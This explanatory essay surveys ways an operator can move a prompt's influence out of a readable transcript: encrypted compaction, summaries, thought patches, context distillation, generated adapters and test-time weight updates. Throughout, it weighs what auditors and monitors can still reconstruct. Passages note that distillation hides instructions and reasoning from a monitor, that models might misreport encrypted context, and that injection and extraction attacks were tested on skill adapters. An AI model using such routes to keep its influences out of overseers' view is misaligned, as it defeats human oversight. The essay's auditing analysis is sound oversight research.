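OpenAI gives quality, cost and speed as reasons for compaction. The arrangement also suits customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data, because the customer keeps the item. OpenAI's *Compaction* doesn't explain why the item is encrypted or who can decrypt it. OpenAI's servers presumably can, since the model has to continue from it. The item may be encrypted because it carries the model's reasoning, which was already encrypted before compaction, according to the documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*.

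OpenAI explains that if a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, automatic compaction also saves the tool's description in the item. The model can then call the tool on later turns, even after repeated compaction, although no readable part of the request describes it.

A customer who logged every message and tool result before compaction still has the visible conversation, but the log doesn't include the model's reasoning or show which parts of the conversation the item kept. A customer who logged only the latest request may also be missing earlier tool results. Suppose the travel assistant once opened a web page that told it to use kilometres. The customer could find the page in a full log, but couldn't tell from the log whether the item still carried the instruction. They could send the item back with a question such as "Which units should you use?" The answer would be useful evidence,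 but the model might leave out or misreport some of what the item contains.

### Summaries in plain text

An application can instead ask a model to summarise old messages in ordinary language. Anyone with the log can then read everything that later responses receive from those messages, but only someone with the originals can see what the summary left out. For example, if a traveller asked for kilometres for driving and miles for flights, and the summary reads "prefers kilometres", nothing in it shows that the request for miles was dropped.

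Kfir and Kfir collected evidence on how often this matters. On 97 questions from LongMemEval, a test of assistants' long-term memory, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92% when it read the whole conversation history. ChatGPT, which used the same model with its own memory system, scored 58%, and Coze, another commercial assistant, 33%. ChatGPT often recorded a fact correctly and then altered it when compressing the history. Coze made most of its errors because it recorded nothing from some conversations.

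These comparisons test whole products, which have since changed, rather than summaries alone. But LongMemEval also found that replacing conversations with summaries or lists of facts generally made answers worse, although lists of facts helped with questions that drew on several conversations. Kfir and Kfir also cite a test by a memory company, Zep, in which the company's retrieval system did better than a model that read the full history of about 115,000 tokens. A shorter context can therefore improve an answer even if it leaves things out.

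### Rebuilding a state from the text

With the original text and the exact version of the model, it is possible to rebuild some of these states but not others:

| Stored state | Are the text and the model version enough? | What else may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Yes, apart from rounding | A record of any edits to the cache or reuse of entries from another context |
| Gist tokens | Yes, if the model is the one trained to use them | The number and position of the gist tokens |
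| Cartridge | No, a new training run would give different numbers | The cartridge file, or the generated questions and answers, the training settings and any documents trained alongside it |
| Fixed-size state | Yes, apart from rounding | The same number format |
| Encrypted item | Not for the customer | The item itself and a provider that still accepts it |
| Plain-text summary | Perhaps not word for word, since the model may choose other words | The summary itself |

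A plain-text summary is easy to save. The model's later state depends only on the summary and the text that follows it, so anyone with both and the weights can recompute that state, even if the summary is wrong. After an encrypted compaction, the customer would need the provider to recompute it.

The same problem affects every other form of state if the model runs on someone else's servers. The customer can keep the text but usually not the weights, so the provider has to recompute the state and can do so only while it keeps that version of the model.

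## Replacing a prompt with a lasting weight change

An operator can also build a prompt's effect into a model's weights, or into an adapter attached to them, and then delete the prompt. A saved cache, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers have calculated these weight changes from a model's activations, trained them from the model's own answers, and built networks that produce them in under a second. All of these methods can lose part of the prompt's effect, and some add effects that the prompt did not have.

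### Thought patches

A token patch reproduces a prompt's effect exactly, but it works for only one token, and calculating it requires the prompt. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues looked for a "thought patch", a single weight change that works reasonably well for every token.

They run the model on sample inputs with the instruction and again without it. For each token i, this gives aᵢ, the attention output without the instruction, and δᵢ, what the instruction adds to it. An exact patch Δ would satisfy Δaᵢ = Wδᵢ for every token. This is usually impossible, so they choose the Δ with the smallest total squared error:

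Δ = (ΣWδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σaᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The first sum contains one rank-1 matrix per token. Multiplying by the inverse of the second sum replaces the division by ‖a‖² in the token patch and corrects for overlap between the tokens' vectors. The inverse exists only if those vectors span the space, so a small sample may not be enough to determine Δ. The usual remedy adds a small number to each diagonal entry of the second sum, which also discourages large values of Δ.

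In the earlier example, W keeps the first entry of a vector and triples the second. "Lyon" has a = (2, 0), "far" has a = (0, 2), and the kilometre instruction adds δ = (0, 1) to both, so Wδ is (0, 3) for both. The first sum has rows (0, 0) and (6, 6), and the second has rows (4, 0) and (0, 4). Δ therefore has rows (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). This is the sum of the two token patches, and it is exact for both tokens. For "Geneva", with a = (2, 2), it gives (0, 6) instead of the correct (0, 3).

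Including "Geneva" in the fit changes the rows of Δ to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second entry of the result should be 3 for every token, but it is now 2 for "Lyon" and "far" and 4 for "Geneva". The total squared error falls from 9 to 3, but the patch is no longer exact for any token. A patch fitted to thousands of tokens is a similar compromise, and the choice of sample inputs determines which tokens it fits best.

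The full method also averages the δᵢ and adds the result to the MLP's output, to make up for what the route around the MLP is missing. Researchers already build steering vectors by averaging differences between activations. Mazzawi and colleagues point out that the average is the best single vector in the least-squares sense, which gives this practice a justification it had lacked.

They tested thought patches on Gemma 3 1B, using five or ten examples for most tasks:

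| Task | With the instruction or facts in the prompt | Patched, with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall one of 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |
| Recall one of the 32 facts, with the question reworded | Not reported | 42.7% |

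The arithmetic result is less certain than it looks because it comes from 20 test questions and is the best of ten fitting steps. The translation scores measure similarity in meaning. Mazzawi and colleagues call the translation and capitals results "highly comparable" to prompting, which overstates the similarity given a fall from 79% to 48%.

Another patch replaced an instruction to rewrite offensive comments without the offence. The original comments had a toxicity of 90.5%. The patched model's rewrites had 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the model with the instruction and 5.6% for the reference versions in the dataset. However, the patched model's rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions, scoring 62 against 68, so they may have lost some of the content along with the offence.

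The invented facts were entries in a small dictionary, each with a key and a value. The researchers fitted the patch using questions such as what a certain key "equals", then tested it by asking what the dictionary stored under that key. Accuracy on the reworded questions was 83% with four entries and 53% with 16. A model with the dictionary in its prompt can look up the entry however the question is phrased. The patch partly depended on the phrasing used to fit it, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. An auditor who asked a patched model about a fact using different phrasing could easily conclude that the model had never received it.

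### Context distillation

Context distillation uses training to find the weight change. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the prompt c and a question x. Another copy, the student, starts with the same weights θ and receives only the question. Training changes the student's weights, θ_c, to minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

averaged over many questions. Here p is the probability that a model gives the answer y, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's.

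Suppose that with the kilometre instruction, the teacher answers in kilometres 90% of the time and in miles 10% of the time. Without it, the student starts at 50% for each. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training brings the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04. If the student overshoots to 99% and 1%, the divergence rises to 0.14. So a well-trained student also copies the teacher's occasional failure to follow the instruction.

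*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique, using a prompt that contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Distilling the prompt freed the context space it had taken up, and the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many, but not all, of the evaluations. The prompt also improved the model's scores on questions about harm, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Someone reading the prompt to find out what the model had learned from it would probably not have predicted this improvement.

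*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to instructions, worked examples and written reasoning. The teacher receives an instruction and a task, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. The student trains on the answer alone, without the instruction or the reasoning. On a test of turning questions into database queries, distilling examples worked 9% better than training on them directly. Several rounds of distillation can also take in more examples than would fit in one context, and new instructions can overwrite old ones. Distilling the reasoning removes both the instruction and the written steps from the transcript a monitor reads, because the student can answer without either.

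In this older form, the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead has the student write the answers without the context. At each token, the training compares the student's probabilities with those of a teacher that has the context. If the student starts an answer with "The drive is 93", for example, the teacher's probabilities show how a model with the kilometre instruction would continue. *When Context Returns* (2026) applies this kind of training to system prompts, including some automatically optimised for a particular model.

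The student learns only what the sample questions elicit. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Doc-to-LoRA* using SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They distilled each passage into an adapter and compared the adapted model's score with the original model's score when it could read the passage. Training on the test question itself gave 99% of that score. Training on 20 other questions about the passage gave 51%, and training on 100 gave 65%. More questions would probably have helped, but 100 already took over ten minutes per passage.

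If the travel company distils its instruction using only questions about driving, the assistant may well go back to miles for flights. An instruction in the prompt can fail too, but anyone reading the transcript can see that the model received it.

A student that gives the same answers as the teacher may compute them differently. *IA2* (2025) found that fine-tuning works better if researchers first train the model to match the activations that examples in the prompt produce, which suggests that training on answers alone does not produce the same activations. A probe or persona vector developed on a prompted model might therefore need retesting before anyone relies on it for the distilled version.

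### Generating an adapter from a document

Distillation is practical for a system prompt that a company uses for months. It is too slow for a document that someone uploads and asks about a minute later. Charakorn and colleagues, most of them at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a hypernetwork that approximates the result of distillation without a new training run for each document. In simplified form, it works as follows:

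1. The target model reads the document once, and the program keeps its activations from every layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork applies attention to those activations, using eight queries that it learned in training. This gives eight vectors, however long the text is.
3. The hypernetwork turns each vector into one row of the matrix A and one column of B. Together, the eight pairs form a rank-8 adapter for that layer.
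4. If the document is longer than about 8,000 tokens, the program splits it into chunks, makes an adapter for each and joins them. Two chunks give a rank-16 adapter, which adds B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ to the weights.
5. The program attaches the adapter to the last matrix of each MLP and drops the document. The model then receives only the question.

The researchers trained the hypernetwork with the same divergence as in ordinary distillation, but they updated the hypernetwork's weights, so it had to learn a procedure that works for any document. The data covered about 3.2 million passages, most of them with ten generated questions. Training for the small Gemma 2 2B took about five days on eight high-end processors. Another target model would need a new hypernetwork.

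In a retrieval test, the researchers hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long text and asked for the number. Gemma 2 2B can process about 8,000 tokens and failed on longer texts. With generated adapters, it found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 MB of extra memory while the model answered, compared with more than 12 GB when the text was in the model's context. But this was an easy test of memory, because the researchers trained a separate hypernetwork for it, always with the same question, so each adapter had to store only four digits.

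Ordinary questions are harder. On SQuAD, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got when it could read the passage. It reached about 91% on a test of applying background knowledge to a new situation, but only 66% on one that often requires counting or arithmetic. Doubling the adapter's rank improved two of the three results.

On longer documents, the results were 86% on one test and 48% and 53% on two others. When the researchers repeated these tests with Mistral 7B, another open model, it did no better with an adapter than with no document. Ordinary distillation also failed on Mistral, and the researchers don't know why.

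By my calculation, a rank-8 adapter for Gemma 2 2B contains about 2.4 million numbers, or 4.8 MB at two bytes each. The 8,000 tokens it can represent would take about 32 KB as text. As with gist tokens, discarding the text saves almost no storage, so an operator could easily keep it for auditors.

### Side effects and hidden inputs

Generated adapters can also change answers to questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from a single sentence, "You are a useful assistant," and asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The model scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.096 with the adapter. An adapter made from an unrelated book chapter reduced the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Ordinary distillation of the same texts did not cause these drops.

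This probably happened because every question in the hypernetwork's training was about the document, so it never had to produce an adapter that left the model's answers to other questions unchanged. The sentence about a useful assistant was the adapter's entire input, but it is a poor guide to the adapter's effects, since someone who read it would have no reason to expect a drop in accuracy.

Adapters can also carry a question instead of a document. In one experiment, the researchers gave the hypernetwork a question and gave the model only the passage. The model's answers contained 59% of the words in the correct answers. Without an adapter, the figure was 89% when the model could read both the question and the passage, and 19% when it could read only the question. The answers were long, which makes them more likely to include the right words by chance. Still, the model sometimes correctly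 answered a question that appeared nowhere in its context, although the hypernetwork had never been trained on questions.

In another experiment, the hypernetwork took the activations of a model that can process images as input and produced adapters for Gemma 2 2B, which can't. Gemma then classified 75% of pictures correctly when choosing among ten labels, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had trained on images. A transcript of this test would show Gemma giving correct labels with no pictures in its input.

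*Doc-to-Atom* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the side effects to the use of one adapter for every question and tries to reduce them. A language model splits the document into small units, such as a single fact or a step in a process, and the system makes a tiny adapter for each. When a question arrives, another component selects the relevant adapters and adds them together. Training penalises any change to the weights when the question is unrelated to the document. Diao and colleagues report better results than Doc-to-LoRA on six question-answering tests, with less memory.

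This design could also help auditors see which parts of the document were active for a given answer, if the operator kept the passage each unit was based on and logged which units the system selected. With a single adapter for the whole document, there would be no selection to log.

Doc-to-LoRA also makes each layer's adapter separately, although the layers have to work together. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets information pass between layers while the hypernetwork generates the adapter. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapters for all layers jointly. It also trains the hypernetwork to imitate the same model with the text in its context.

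### The Internalizer

Until recently, nobody had generated adapters from text for a model with more than about 14 billion parameters. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated them for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion.

Training a hypernetwork for a model as large as DeepSeek takes a lot of compute, because every training step has to run the large model. Devine and colleagues put most of the hypernetwork into a shared core that works with any target model, and connected it to each target through thin input and output layers. They trained the core on five small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, then added new input and output layers for DeepSeek and continued training for about three days on 64 processors. In a smaller experiment with very short texts, a frozen core trained only on small models passed 90% accuracy on DeepSeek, while a hypernetwork trained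 from scratch was still below 75% after the same number of steps.

The training task was to reproduce the document. The model received the instruction "Reproduce the document." and an adapter, so only the adapter could supply information specific to the document. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly. Without the adapter, DeepSeek predicted 63.4% of the same tokens, because much of any text is easy to guess from what comes before. The adapter removed about 59% of the errors.

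These figures come from teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct text up to each point and predicts only the next token. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't affect later ones, whereas it would if the model wrote the document itself. If every token had an independent 84.9% chance of being right, the model would reproduce a run of 20 tokens without error about 4% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true rate for such runs could be quite different, but Devine and colleagues didn't measure it.

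The score also counts every token equally, although some matter much more than others. If a contract contains the sentence "The deposit is 4,750 euros", a model that gets everything right except the number scores high but can't correctly answer how much the deposit is. Devine and colleagues note that names and numbers are among the hardest tokens to store, so they gave extra weight to wrong predictions during training. They have not yet tested whether the model can answer questions about a document from the adapter, or compared the adapter with putting the same document in DeepSeek's context.

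The method also stops working on documents longer than those it was trained on. At 8,192 tokens, predictions were barely better than without the adapter. At 16,384 tokens, the adapter lowered accuracy to between 22% and 25%, compared with 59% to 68% for the unmodified model. An operator would have to check the length of every document, because the hypernetwork produces an adapter even when the document is too long.

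Devine and colleagues expect that the most useful approach will be to keep the document in the context and also attach the adapter to improve accuracy. The transcript would then still contain the document, but a complete record would also have to include the adapter.

They also cite work by Gao and colleagues (2026) on why generated adapters fail. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, wrong answers tended to occur when activations in the later layers differed greatly from those of the same model with the full text in its context. This correlation doesn't prove that the difference caused the errors. Accuracy also rose steadily with the rank of the adapter. An operator could check an adapter by running some questions with the adapter and again with the full text in context, then comparing activations in the later layers, but only before deleting the text.

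### Turning an agent's instructions into adapters

Many AI agents use skill files, which are written procedures for a kind of task, such as searching for a fact or handling a tool failure. The agent's software normally pastes the relevant file into the context at every step of a task. *LatentSkill* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead converts each file into an adapter, and *Parametric Skills* (2026) does the same for coding agents.

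Yu and colleagues trained their hypernetwork in two stages. They first trained it on about 171,000 skill files from GitHub to produce adapters that let the model reproduce each file. They then trained it on 737 complete records of OpenAI's o3 model carrying out tasks, so that its adapters would make the model use a skill rather than just recite it.

They tested the adapters on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model completed 52.9% of tasks with the skill file in its prompt and 74.3% with the adapter. On a second set of tasks, set in rooms that the training hadn't covered, the figures were 56.0% and 69.4%. With the adapter, the model also processed about 64% fewer tokens at each step. On questions that required searching for information, the score rose only from 32.6% to 35.6%.

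The comparison is uneven because the prompted model had not been trained on o3's records. But the records alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers trained the whole model on those records and kept the skill file in its prompt, it completed only 53.6% of the first set of tasks.

An operator can multiply the adapter by a number to make the skill's influence stronger or weaker. On the first set of tasks, the success rate was 43.6% at strength 0, 74.3% at 0.6 and 22.9% at 1.2. On the second set, it fell to 8.2% at strength 1.2. The headline result matches the best of the nine strengths tested, so it may be slightly too high. An auditor who has the adapter file but not the strength setting could therefore reconstruct a model that behaves very differently from the one in use. An agent can also use several skills at once by adding their adapters together, so the auditor would need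 every file and every setting.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in removing the readable skill from the prompt, because companies may want to keep their procedures private. They also tested an attack that uses text in the prompt to try to hijack the agent. The attack reduced the agent's success rate from 52.9% to 8.6% with the skill in the prompt and from 74.3% to 38.6% with the adapter. The adapter therefore helped, but the attack still nearly halved the agent's success rate.

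Another attack tried to extract the skill. The researchers report how well the agent performed its tasks during this attack, but not how much of the skill it revealed. The hypernetwork first learned to make adapters that let the model write out the skill file, so a user might still get some of the file by asking. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tries to recover skill files from the adapters themselves.

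### Who would use each method

| Method | What an operator needs to make the change | What the model can lose | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought patch | A few examples, run with and without the instruction | Facts, when a question uses new wording, and some simple abilities | Research, or a short instruction that never changes |
| Context distillation | Many sample questions and a training run | Whatever the sample questions don't cover | A system prompt that a company sends with every request |
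| Doc-to-LoRA | A trained hypernetwork and less than a second per document | Details of long documents and accuracy on unrelated questions | Repeated questions about one document, especially on a device with little memory |
| Internalizer | A trained hypernetwork for a large model | Some exact wording, and nearly everything beyond 4,096 tokens | Further training for tasks such as answering questions about manuals |
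| LatentSkill | A trained hypernetwork and a skill file | Performance, if the strength is wrong | Agents that repeat a procedure many times, or companies that want to keep it private |

Adapters from a hypernetwork are easier to rebuild than distilled ones because the same text, hypernetwork and target model give the same adapter every time, apart from rounding differences. Distilled adapters, like cartridges, depend on a particular training run.

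*vSFT* (2026) points out that a hypernetwork lets people store and edit adapters as ordinary text and generate the weights only when they need them. An operator who worked this way would have a readable record of everything that went into the weights. To make the record complete, they would also have to note which version of the hypernetwork generated each adapter, and when and at what strength the model used it.

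Charakorn and colleagues suggest safety instructions as "prime candidates" for this kind of conversion, because the model needs them in every conversation. But they tested whether the model could answer questions about documents, not whether it would still refuse a dangerous request after a safety instruction had moved from the prompt into an adapter. The sentence that halved the model's score on unrelated questions also looked much like the opening of a system prompt. An operator who converts a safety instruction would need to rerun the safety tests on the converted model and include requests unlike the training questions.

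## Models that update their weights during use

With distillation and generated adapters, an operator builds a chosen text into the weights before deploying the model. Some experimental models instead change part of their weights as they read. Researchers call this test-time training, where "test time" means the period when a model is in use. These updates change the weights the model uses to process later text, whereas Dherin and colleagues' implicit updates are only a mathematical description.

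### How a model trains on its input

Any text can serve as training data for next-token prediction, because every token is the correct answer to the question of what follows the tokens before it. The model goes through its input like this:

1. A chunk of text arrives, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it.
2. A program calculates the loss for each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0.
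3. The program works out how the average loss depends on each weight it may change, and moves those weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
4. The model reads the next chunk with the new weights.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the update for chunk i as

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here b is the number of tokens in the chunk, ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and ∇ℓₜ is its gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. The sum covers the tokens in the chunk, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

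Suppose a single weight W sets the log-odds that the travel assistant writes "kilometres" rather than "miles" after a number. W starts at 0, which gives "kilometres" a probability of 50%. The first chunk contains four distances, three in kilometres and one in miles. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for each "kilometres" and +0.5 for "miles", so the average is −0.25. With a learning rate of 2, W rises to 0.5 and the probability of "kilometres" to 62%. A second chunk with the same mix raises it to 68%, and after many such chunks it would settle at 75%, the share of distances given in kilometres. If someone then deleted the text, the model would still favour kilometres.

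This loss trains the model to predict a text, which is different from following it. A training step on the sentence "Give all distances in kilometres" makes that sentence more likely, but may not make the model use kilometres. A step on a complaint that quotes a rude reply would also make the rude reply slightly more likely. A person who reads the text as an instruction or a complaint could therefore misjudge its effect on the weights.

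### TTT-E2E

Tandon and colleagues' method, end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E), starts with a transformer in which each token attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. Information from older text can reach the model only through the updated weights. The model takes one training step per 1,000-token chunk, so a context of 128,000 tokens produces 128 steps. The chunks must be shorter than the attention window so that attention covers recent text until the model has trained on it.

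Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks are updated during use. Updating the attention and normalisation layers as well made training unstable. In a model with 24 blocks, updating only the last one or three didn't store enough for the model to keep up with full attention on long texts. Updating the last six did, and updating twelve worked about as well. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed during use, which is meant to protect what the model learned in its original training. In a model with 760 million parameters, 88 million change, which take up 176 MB at two bytes each.

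Test-time training needs starting weights that predict well after a few more training steps, whereas ordinary training produces weights that predict well as they are. The researchers therefore use meta-learning, which treats every training text as if the model were already in use. They update the weights on the text step by step, average the losses along the way, and adjust the starting weights to reduce that average. Calculating this adjustment requires gradients of gradients, because changing the starting weights also changes each step.

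In one test, a small transformer had its attention removed, so it could see only the current token when predicting the next one. Updating its weights during use helped only slightly from an ordinary starting point. With a meta-learned starting point, the same kind of update made the model perform almost as well as one with full attention.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed its input 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention, because the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Its average prediction loss was also slightly lower at every length tested. Not all of that advantage comes from learning during use, since it appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this early advantage arises because the starting weights only have to suit the current text, and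 later updates will adapt them to later text. The updates do explain why the model keeps its advantage on long texts, where a model with the same attention window but no updates falls behind.

Exact recall is another matter. In one test, the researchers hid a pass-key in a long text and asked the model for it:

| Length of text in tokens | Share of the text inside the 8,000-token window | TTT-E2E | Same window, no updates | Full attention |
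|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The scores for TTT-E2E are close to those in the second column. If the pass-keys were spread evenly through the texts, the model found the ones still inside the attention window and almost none of the others. When it had to find a longer code in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 64% for full attention. The updates therefore store something that improves prediction, perhaps the subject and style of the text, but hardly any exact details. If an auditor asked such a model to repeat an early passage, it might be unable to, even though the passage was still affecting its answers.

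The main practical obstacle is slow training. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, it took 3.4 times as long as for a standard transformer because it required computing gradients of gradients.

### Updating models that already exist

Most earlier designs gave each layer its own small task of predicting a token's value from its key. Linear attention is a simple case, in which one training step on that task produces the matrix M described earlier. Tandon and colleagues replaced these separate tasks with the model's overall prediction loss. In a model with 760 million parameters, updating on the separate tasks reduced the prediction loss from 2.827 to 2.818, while updating on the prediction loss itself reduced it to 2.805. At 2.805, the model gave the correct token about 2% more probability, on average, than it did without updates.

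A company with a finished model would probably not want to train a new one from scratch. In-Place TTT (2026) avoids the need for this by updating the last matrix in some of the model's existing MLPs. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) keeps this design but changes what the update stores. Both methods need some further training before the model can use its updates.

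For each token, the update adds a matrix vzᵀ, where z is the vector that the MLP's last matrix receives for that token and v is the vector it should learn to produce in response. This is a rank-1 change like the token patch, but the program actually adds it to the weights. In-Place TTT uses a small trained network to compute v from the activations of several neighbouring tokens. TTT-NTP, a method from Ouyang and colleagues, uses only the activations of the next token, on the grounds that the model itself uses these to predict the text that follows.

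During the further training, the program adds up these small matrices chunk by chunk. When the model is in use, the whole prompt is available at once, so the program does something closer to a thought patch. It runs the model over the prompt, collects z and v for up to the last 8,192 tokens, and uses least squares to find the single change that fits them best. It then adds this change to the matrix, generates the answer, and restores the original weights.

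TTT-NTP improved four open models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on 13 long-context tasks. It improved Llama-3.1-8B by 5.6 points and Mistral 7B by 3.7 on questions about real long documents. In-Place TTT used the same data and computation but didn't outperform the original models on the 13 tasks, so the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

These gains may seem small next to a 2.7-fold increase in speed, but the two projects had different aims. Tandon and colleagues use weight updates to replace most of attention. Ouyang and colleagues keep full attention, so the model can still look up an exact number in its prompt, and use the updates to help the model find information it already has access to.

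### When the update disappears

How much a transcript leaves out depends mainly on how long the updated weights last. TTT-NTP discards them after each answer, and TTT-E2E goes back to its starting weights for each new text. In both cases, all the text that shaped the updated weights is in the current context, so the transcript is a complete record if the auditor also has the starting weights and the update settings.

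Replaying a run takes some care. With TTT-NTP, the prompt's KV cache comes from the original weights and the answer from the changed ones, so a replay has to use both sets of weights. With TTT-E2E, if an auditor deletes a paragraph and reruns the model to measure the paragraph's influence, every later chunk boundary also moves, so some of the difference could come from the new boundaries.

Some systems train on more than the text they receive. Tandon and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system that performed at silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For a hard problem, it first generated easier problems and trained on those. A log containing only the original problem and the proof would omit the easier problems and the training.

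In the second group, the update lasts for a session. For *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) built an experimental chat service that trains a LoRA adapter on the user's latest message after each reply and deletes the adapter when the session ends. Suppose a traveller asks for kilometres in the first message, and the application later drops that message to save space. The request is no longer in the context, but the service has already trained the adapter on it. An auditor who investigates the next day has to rebuild the adapter from all the messages in their original order. The training also sets some values to zero at random, so an exact reconstruction requires the random seed.

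In the third group, the change lasts until someone replaces the weights. It can affect a single customer, as with the adapters that the start-up Engram trains for teams. It can also affect every user, as at Cursor, a code editor company that retrains its models on how programmers respond to them.

| When the update disappears | Example | What a transcript of the current conversation omits | What an auditor also needs |
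|---|---|---|---|
| After one input | TTT-E2E, TTT-NTP | None of the text behind the update | The starting weights and update settings |
| After one input, with generated exercises | AlphaProof | The exercises | The exercises and training settings |
| At the end of the session | The chat service built by Feng and colleagues | Any earlier messages dropped from the context | The whole session, the update settings and the random seed |
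| Never, for one customer | Engram | The team's documents and past conversations | The adapter in use at that moment |
| Never, for all customers | Cursor | Other people's interactions with the model | The exact version of the weights |

The last two rows differ in who can investigate a strange answer. A team could in principle search its own documents for the source, but a Cursor customer couldn't, because the cause may lie in the behaviour of thousands of other users. In every case, even a complete record would include weights that nobody can interpret.

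### What is in use in late 2026

Cursor has the best-documented products of this kind in use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore averages 0.15, and one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted a 28% higher proportion of them.

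This kind of training works properly only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release new versions quickly. At the time, releasing one and collecting the next batch of data took an hour and a half to two hours. Cursor says most other providers release a new model only every few months.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests. Cursor releases the new version if the results are good. In a comparison on real users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in place, and users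 sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The weights stay fixed while the model writes a response and change only when Cursor releases a new version, so this isn't test-time training in the narrow sense. But two users who type the same request on the same day may get different versions of the model.

On Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an investor's podcast, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin described a future in which everyone has their own model and the models "are always training". For now, the company trains one model per team, because teams have collected more material than individuals have. Engram writes that each model spends "the equivalent of hundreds of years studying your context". In August 2026, AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* listed Engram's first product as a service that lets agents draw on a large shared workspace. Engram's projects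 with Notion (shared documents) and Harvey (legal software) were still in development, and its work with Microsoft 365 was a pilot.

Engram's other co-founder on the podcast, Dan Biderman, said that a trained model can use 100 times fewer tokens because it doesn't have to search for and reread the same files. This would also give a monitor less to read. An agent that looks up a company's hiring procedure leaves its searches and the passages it found in the transcript, while a model that has the procedure in its weights can answer in one line. Engram's research with Harvey combines trained weights with written notes and document search, so the transcript would still show some of what the model looked up.

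Another company, Writer, may already sell something similar. Radical Ventures, an investor in Writer, describes the company's "self-evolving models" as an early commercial example that periodically moves recent insights into the weights. The investor's description doesn't establish how often the weights change or for whom.

The major laboratories have been more cautious. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). In March, *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explained that praising a deployed frontier model in a chat doesn't affect its weights. Laboratories can still use conversations to train later models, as Anthropic does with conversations that users have agreed to share, but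 the model those users are talking to stays the same.

Biderman said that the large laboratories treat memory mostly as a product feature and put most of their money and staff into a single, more capable general model. He has an interest in saying so, since Engram competes with them for customers and researchers, but his account fits products such as ChatGPT's text-based memory.

Writers disagree about whether this will change. *When Memories Get Good* argues that text memories and summaries will make models quite good at learning from experience during 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people think, and warns that some alignment research assumes frozen weights. The disagreement depends on whether a model can learn enough from notes. Lin thinks it can't, because a model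 has to know what to look for before it can search, and some useful connections occur only to someone who already has both facts in mind. If notes are enough, monitors will mostly still have a readable record of what models learn.

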